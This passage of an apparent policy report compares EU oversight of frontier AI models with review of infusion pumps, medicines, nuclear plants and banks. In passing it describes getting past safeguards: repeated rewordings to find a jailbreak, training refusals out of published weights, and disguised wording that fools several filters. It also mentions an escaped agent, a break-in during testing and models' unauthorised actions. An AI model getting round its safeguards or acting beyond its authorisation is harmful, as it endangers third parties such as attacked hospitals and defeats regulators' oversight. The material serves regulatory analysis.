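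Chinese officials recognise the frontier risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses cyberattacks, knowledge about weapons and loss of human control. But the framework is only guidance, and under the binding procedure officials would examine a chatbot that discusses politics more closely than a powerful hacking model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

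### Twenty jurisdictions, few duties on developers

Most countries host no frontier developer and have to regulate models made elsewhere. An August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues covered 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas it examined: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

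Those figures overstate how common regulation is. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in documents such as strategies and guidance. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in all four areas, but only five had more than one in each. About three-quarters of the laws and other documents did not define general-purpose AI, which makes it harder to tell whether they apply to the developer of a model or only to the businesses that use it.

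The duties usually fall on those businesses. A bank might have to report a cyberattack under a financial regulator's existing rules, while the company that made the attacker's model has no duty to report anything. The survey also found that prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how people use an AI system as what the system can do. A prohibition on using AI to hack a hospital lets the police charge the attacker, but it doesn't require anyone to find out before release whether the model makes such attacks easier.

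Almost none of the official bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on their findings. The UK's AISI is typical in this respect, although it is unusually good at testing.

These countries may benefit from the EU's rules without copying them, because a provider that makes a model safer for Europe may sell the same model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of how large this benefit will be. One is that it will be small, because a company can sell an identical model worldwide and prepare fuller documentation only for Europe, which costs little compared with building the model. The other is that the Code will become a worldwide minimum for its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and separate versions for each market would be costly.

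The second view is more convincing for safeguards that a company builds in during training, such as teaching a model to refuse to write exploits, than for filters and customer checks, which a company can switch off country by country. A company can keep information within one market even more easily, because the Model Report goes to the AI Office and the public may see only a summary.

The AI Office could pass some of that information on. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. But the article refers to those countries' "regulatory authorities", and neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. The EU might therefore have to send a warning about an escaped agent to a different part of the British or American government, and rely on officials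 there to pass it on to the people who test the models.

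## How this differs from conventional product safety review

A provider doesn't need a certificate to release an AI model that can break into company networks. Infusion pumps, which push medicine into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets, illustrate how the EU reviews dangerous products. A firm normally needs a certificate before it can sell them there.

### An infusion pump, from design to recall

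The maker of an infusion pump first states its intended purpose, for example to give painkillers to adults in hospital, with a trained nurse in charge. This statement determines which laws apply and how strict the review is. The maker must also plan for foreseeable mistakes. A tired nurse may type 50 instead of 5.0, so the pump might ask for confirmation of an unusually high dose. But product law deals mostly with lawful, predictable behaviour, and the maker doesn't have to design a pump that a nurse couldn't use to murder a patient.

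The law then sets essential requirements, which describe the result and leave the design to the maker. A pump must deliver doses accurately enough to keep the patient safe, and must prevent or warn of dangerous errors in the amount. European lawmakers used to write technical details into legislation, which was slow because every government had to agree. In 1985 they began to leave them to standards bodies.

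A harmonised standard turns the essential requirements into criteria a laboratory can check. For example, testers might set an infusion pump to 5 millilitres an hour, weigh the liquid that comes out and see whether the error stays within 5%. A maker that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. It may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

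The maker then shows that the product meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. DG GROW (2024), the European Commission's department for industry, describes assessment by the maker alone as the preferred route for products of low to medium risk. Because a pump can kill, its assessment usually requires a notified body. This is an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has judged competent and reported to the Commission. The notified body examines the pump's design and test results, audits the maker's quality system and issues a certificate that lasts up to five years.

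The maker then signs a declaration that the pump meets the law and puts the CE mark on it. As DG GROW explains, the mark is the maker's own declaration, though many people take it for a government seal of approval. The notified body's number appears beside the mark on a pump.

Once the pump is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect the paperwork or test the pump in a laboratory. If the pump is dangerous, they can order the maker to repair it, stop selling it or recall it from hospitals. The maker must report a death within 10 days and most other serious incidents within 15, the same deadlines as in the Code. The maker also updates a safety report every year, and the notified body audits it regularly.

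These later checks matter because reviewers miss many problems before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration also reviews infusion pumps before sale, yet it received about 56,000 reports of harmful events involving them between 2005 and 2009, and makers carried out 87 recalls. A certificate is also weak protection against fraud. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body certified its quality system. The EU later required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers.

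### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a company builds a triage tool on a frontier model. A nurse in an emergency department enters a patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and the tool suggests how soon the patient should see a doctor. The model can also break into computer networks, although nobody at the hospital uses it for that.

The tool is both a medical device and a high-risk AI system, the AI Act's category for uses that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software for robot-assisted surgery as another example. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, AI in a medical device is automatically high-risk if device law requires a notified body, which it does for the vast majority of such products. The Act separately lists emergency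 triage as a high-risk use. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act, a tool that is high-risk on both grounds follows the device procedure. The notified body checks the tool as a device and against the Act's requirements on subjects such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

Because the tool has one purpose, its maker can design a fairly decisive test. Suppose the maker claims that the tool recognises at least 95% of patients who need immediate care. If it recognises 97 of 100 such patients in a trial, that isn't quite enough to support the claim, because a tool with a true rate of just over 92% would do at least this well about one time in 20. But if it recognises 970 of 1,000, its true rate is almost certainly above 95%.

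A clinical trial could not show whether a general-purpose AI model is safe, however many patients it enrolled, because the model's provider has to consider everything that people might do with it.

| | The triage tool | The model on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | One finished product | The model, with the tools and settings that people may give it |
| Purpose | Sorting emergency patients by urgency | None fixed |
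| Main source of harm | Mistakes, such as rating a heart attack as minor | Deliberate misuse and the model's own unauthorised actions, as well as mistakes |
| Test standard | Device law and the AI Act's high-risk requirements, with harmonised standards where they exist | "State-of-the-art" evaluation, with the voluntary Code as a guide |
| Who certifies | A notified body, after which the maker signs a declaration | Nobody. The provider decides, and the AI Office can question the decision |
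| When review ends | The review before sale ends with a certificate, but audits and monitoring continue | It has no formal end, and the provider reassesses the model as it or its use changes |
| What counts as a pass | The tool meets each requirement, and its benefits to patients outweigh the remaining risks | The provider finds the systemic risks acceptable under limits it chose itself |

The two regimes meet where the tool's maker needs information from the model's provider, such as the model's known weaknesses. The Digital Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the provider will supply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how this would work for a maker that downloads a free model without contacting its provider.

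Updates are also a problem, because the notified body assessed the tool with a particular version of the model, and a substantial change may require a new assessment. The maker therefore has a reason to keep the old version, even if the provider's new one has better protection against misuse.

When a medical triage tool is built on a general-purpose model, national authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. This is true even if the same company built both, because under the Digital Omnibus, the Office's power over products that providers build on their own models doesn't extend to medical devices or other products covered by the safety laws listed in the AI Act.

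The rules on systemic risk are already enforceable, while the more conventional rules for the triage tool are not. According to the European Parliament's summary of the amendment, high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The tool belongs to both groups, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier date. Lawmakers postponed these duties because the standards and national authorities were not ready. In the meantime, the tool has to comply with device law.

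The tool's legal position could change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would make device law the main framework for medical AI, and very few provisions of the AI Act would then apply to it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Device makers had asked for this during the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus but did not get it. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament was due to vote on the new proposal in December. The proposal would not change the duties of the model's provider.

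### No purpose to test against

A pump maker can narrow its responsibility by narrowing the pump's intended purpose. If the instructions restrict the pump to adults, the maker doesn't have to prove that it is safe for newborn babies. Similarly, under the Digital Omnibus, a company that sells a finished AI system can state clearly that nobody may turn it into a high-risk system. The company then has no duty to help a hospital that does so anyway.

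The provider of a model with systemic risk can't escape its duties by prohibiting hacking in the terms of use, because the Act covers reasonably foreseeable harm and criminals can be expected to ignore the terms. But because the model has no fixed purpose, the provider has to decide which uses to investigate, and no single measurement can complete the assessment the way flow rate can for a pump.

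Even a narrow purpose doesn't make a model easy to test. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it for the same purpose with different people around the machine, the model lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

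### Misusers, and victims who never bought the product

A patient on a medical pump bears its risks but also gets its benefits, and the hospital can switch to a safer brand. When criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been a customer of the model's provider. The provider's customers may be satisfied, so it will lose few of them by neglecting this risk. This is a good reason to regulate such harm, but it also means the provider can't learn about it from customer complaints.

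Deliberate misuse also changes what a failure rate means. A pump that fails once in 1,000 uses doesn't fail more often after someone discovers the fault. But suppose a model's safeguards fail on one request in 1,000. An ordinary user who makes ten unusual requests has about a 1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who tries 3,000 different wordings has about a 95% chance, and can then reuse the successful wording and share it with others.

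### What changes after release

A drug pump's maximum delivery rate depends on its motor, and the manufacturer can measure it. A model's abilities are harder to establish because users may find better ways to draw them out. In 2022, researchers in Japan and at Google raised a language model's score on an arithmetic test from 17.7% to 78.7% without changing the model, by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. Evaluators who had tested it without that phrase might have reasonably but wrongly concluded that it was bad at arithmetic.

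People can also remove safeguards. If a technician disables the alarm on one pump, the other pumps still have theirs. But if a provider publishes a model's weights, one person can train the refusals out of a copy and put that copy online for everyone.

Recalls are less effective for AI models whose weights have been released, because the weights can be copied. If a manufacturer gets back 4,500 of 5,000 faulty pumps, it has removed 90% of the danger. But if 10,000 people have downloaded a model's weights and 9,990 of them delete their copies, the other ten can still share theirs with anyone. Restricting who receives the weights may not prevent them from spreading. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly.

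The lack of prior approval matters most for models with published weights, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. A provider that keeps the weights on its own computers can still add a filter, ban a user or shut the model down.

### Where the contrast is overdrawn

Product safety law also covers complex and dangerous products, and the rules for general-purpose models are only partly new. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that EU lawmakers modelled the AI Act's conformity assessments on product safety law and added the separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Those rules still use much of the vocabulary of product safety law, including "placing on the market", harmonised standards and recall.

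Makers assess most ordinary goods themselves, without prior approval. The EU normally reserves this self-assessment for products of low or medium risk, but the AI Act allows it for models that it treats as more dangerous than the rest. Yet the EU requires outside approval for some less powerful AI. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office is responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before sale when the same company makes both the system and its model, and notified bodies carry out the assessments on its behalf. In practice, this mainly concerns biometric systems, such as facial recognition.

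Product regulators also deal with attackers. In 2015, the Food and Drug Administration urged American hospitals to stop using a type of infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital's network could have changed the dose. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of most connected products, such as home routers, to design them to resist attack and to fix security flaws after sale. (Medical devices have their own security rules.) Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

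These laws protect a product, such as a router, from attackers. But a model capable of hacking may be secure itself and still help a criminal attack other systems, so a review that looks only for security flaws in the product could miss this risk.

The AI Act's new ban on "nudification" comes closer to addressing misuse. It covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A system built for another purpose can also fall under the ban if it readily produces such images and its maker hasn't installed adequate safeguards. The maker must account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around the safeguards. The victims are often people who have never used the system, so product-style rules can cover deliberate harm to strangers. But this ban is easier to apply than a ban on hacking help would be, because sexual images made without consent have hardly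 any legitimate use, while attackers and defenders may want the same exploit.

### Medicines

A medicine needs approval before sale even if its maker is convinced it is safe. The company usually tests it on a few people, then on larger groups, and finally compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo. Under current EU rules, the European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess the evidence for most new medicines, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reports that the European Parliament backed a reform in November.

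Testing of a medicine continues after approval, and regulators require companies and doctors to keep reporting side effects, because earlier trials can miss serious harms. Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no case, but if a million people then take the medicine, about 100 of them will suffer liver failure. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Tens of millions of people had taken it by the time its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

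Staged approval is probably the most useful practice AI regulators could borrow. The EU can authorise a promising medicine on incomplete evidence for a year at a time if the company keeps collecting data. An authority could similarly let a provider offer a hacking-capable model to vetted cyber defenders first, and widen access if monitoring found little misuse. Anthropic began with limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it chose the recipients and the timing itself. Prescriptions are another precedent. Doctors control access to strong painkillers partly because some people would misuse or resell them.

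Medicines agencies license a drug for a stated illness, dose and group of patients, so they can compare its benefits with its harms. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other illnesses, but it still has far fewer uses than a general-purpose AI model, which can be applied to thousands of unrelated tasks. The patient also receives most of a drug's benefit and most of its harm, whereas a model may benefit a software company while harming a hospital. Regulators couldn't decide how to weigh that benefit against that harm from trial results alone, even if the trial were perfect.

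### Nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they start with an event such as a broken pipe, list the safety systems that should respond, and estimate how often each would fail. They then combine these figures to estimate the chance of damage to the reactor's core. The American regulator's benchmark is one such accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

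The method resembles the chain of stages in the hospital attack, but nuclear engineers have more experience with failures that share a cause. Suppose a model's refusals and the separate program that checks its answers each miss one dangerous request in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss one in 10,000. Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats the other as well, such as a disguised wording that fools both. The chance that both fail is then:

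(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.0011

That is about one in 900, or 11 times the first estimate. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors, and three cores melted. By the end of that year, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and at least five cores had been severely damaged, roughly one for every 3,000 reactor-years. The reactors varied too much for this record to test the American benchmark fairly, but it is a good reason to distrust any estimate that treats safeguards as independent.

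To protect nuclear plants from deliberate attacks, governments define a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand, including their numbers, weapons and inside help. An AI regulator could similarly specify the skill, money and time of the attackers that every provider must test its safeguards against. A common description would stop providers from choosing weak attackers for their scenarios and make the results easier to compare.

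Engineers can do a probabilistic assessment of a plant only if they know its parts and how often they fail. They have decades of records for pumps and valves. A model's provider has no similar records for a new kind of agent, and can't inspect a model's parameters the way an engineer inspects a valve. The provider also changes the design every few months. A precise figure for the yearly chance of catastrophe would be mostly guesswork, although mapping the chain of events that could lead to one could still reveal a missing safeguard.

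### Bank supervision

A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor oversees the whole institution rather than approving each loan. The supervisor inspects the bank's records and can restrict its business or remove its managers. This approach suits AI companies in one respect, because a provider's poor security affects all its models, including any it never sells. The embedded evaluators the AI Office is considering would resemble bank examiners who spend long periods at one institution.

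Signatories to the EU GPAI Code of Practice must divide responsibility for risk between the people who own a risk, those who support and monitor them, those who provide independent assurance and those who oversee the arrangement, much as banks do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates the Code's requirements to best practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for providers.

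Bank supervisors also have experience with companies that measure their own risk. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses, and regulators found that these models could produce very different results for similar loans. International rules therefore set a floor which, once fully in force, will require a bank's risk-weighted assets, the basis for its capital requirement, to be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own model gives €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

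An AI regulator could similarly set minimum safeguards. For example, it could require identity checks and continuous monitoring for any model that completes a standard hacking range, however low the provider estimates the risk to be. The provider could still argue for other safeguards, but these two would remain mandatory.

Supervisors also give many banks the same stress test. In 2024, the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had got past their defences. The AI Office could likewise ask every major provider how it would handle the same emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights, and compare the responses.

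Capital requirements suit AI providers poorly. They work for banks because a bank's losses are financial and fall on the bank first. No amount of capital held by a model's provider would stop an attack or reverse a death. Capital or insurance could pay compensation, but only if victims could show which model the attackers used. Bank supervision also relies on long records of losses and a large, experienced staff, and the AI Office has neither.

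### License the model, or regulate its uses?

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The EU has since adopted a version of Montgomery's approach for high-risk products. It also regulates the most capable models, but does not require them to be licensed.

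The case for licensing is that some mistakes are permanent and others do their damage very quickly. Before the public could use a model, the provider would have to show the AI Office the full test results and persuade it that the risk was acceptable. It is also strange that a triage tool needs outside approval when the far more capable model inside it does not.

The best argument against requiring a licence is that an authority can't usefully do so until it knows what a model must do to get one. A pump can be tested on whether it delivers the right dose, but nobody has an equally good test for a model with no fixed purpose. Officials might therefore approve a dangerous model and give it undeserved credibility, or delay a safe one that hospitals need for defence. The largest companies could also afford the procedure most easily. And a licence for release would not have prevented the break-in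 at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. To cover such incidents, the authority would have to license development too, as nuclear regulators license a plant's construction as well as its operation.

Supporters of regulating uses point out that the same model can be harmless in a spelling checker and dangerous in a triage tool. A stated use gives the regulator something to measure, and a medical authority knows much more about missed heart attacks than the AI Office does. This approach also spares researchers and small firms whose products pose little danger. It works well for biased hiring or bad medical advice, because an identifiable company sells the product and can correct it.

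Conventional product safety review works badly for cyber offence. Criminals don't submit their hacking software for conformity assessment, and any prosecution comes after the damage is done, for example after a hospital has lost its records. The model's provider may be the only law-abiding company that could have prevented the attack. If the provider publishes the model's weights, it may be able to prevent such attacks only before release.

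The EU could add a waiting period without creating a full licensing system. It already does this for large mergers, where companies must notify the Commission and wait, normally up to 25 working days, while it decides whether to clear the deal or investigate further. A similar rule would require the provider to deliver its complete Model Report a month before release, and would let the AI Office extend the wait if it had specific doubts. The AI Office would still need skilled staff, and a month's delay could hurt the provider, since a rival may release a better model in the meantime. The delay is easiest to justify for models whose weights the provider intends to publish, because the AI Office could not withdraw the weights once they were public.
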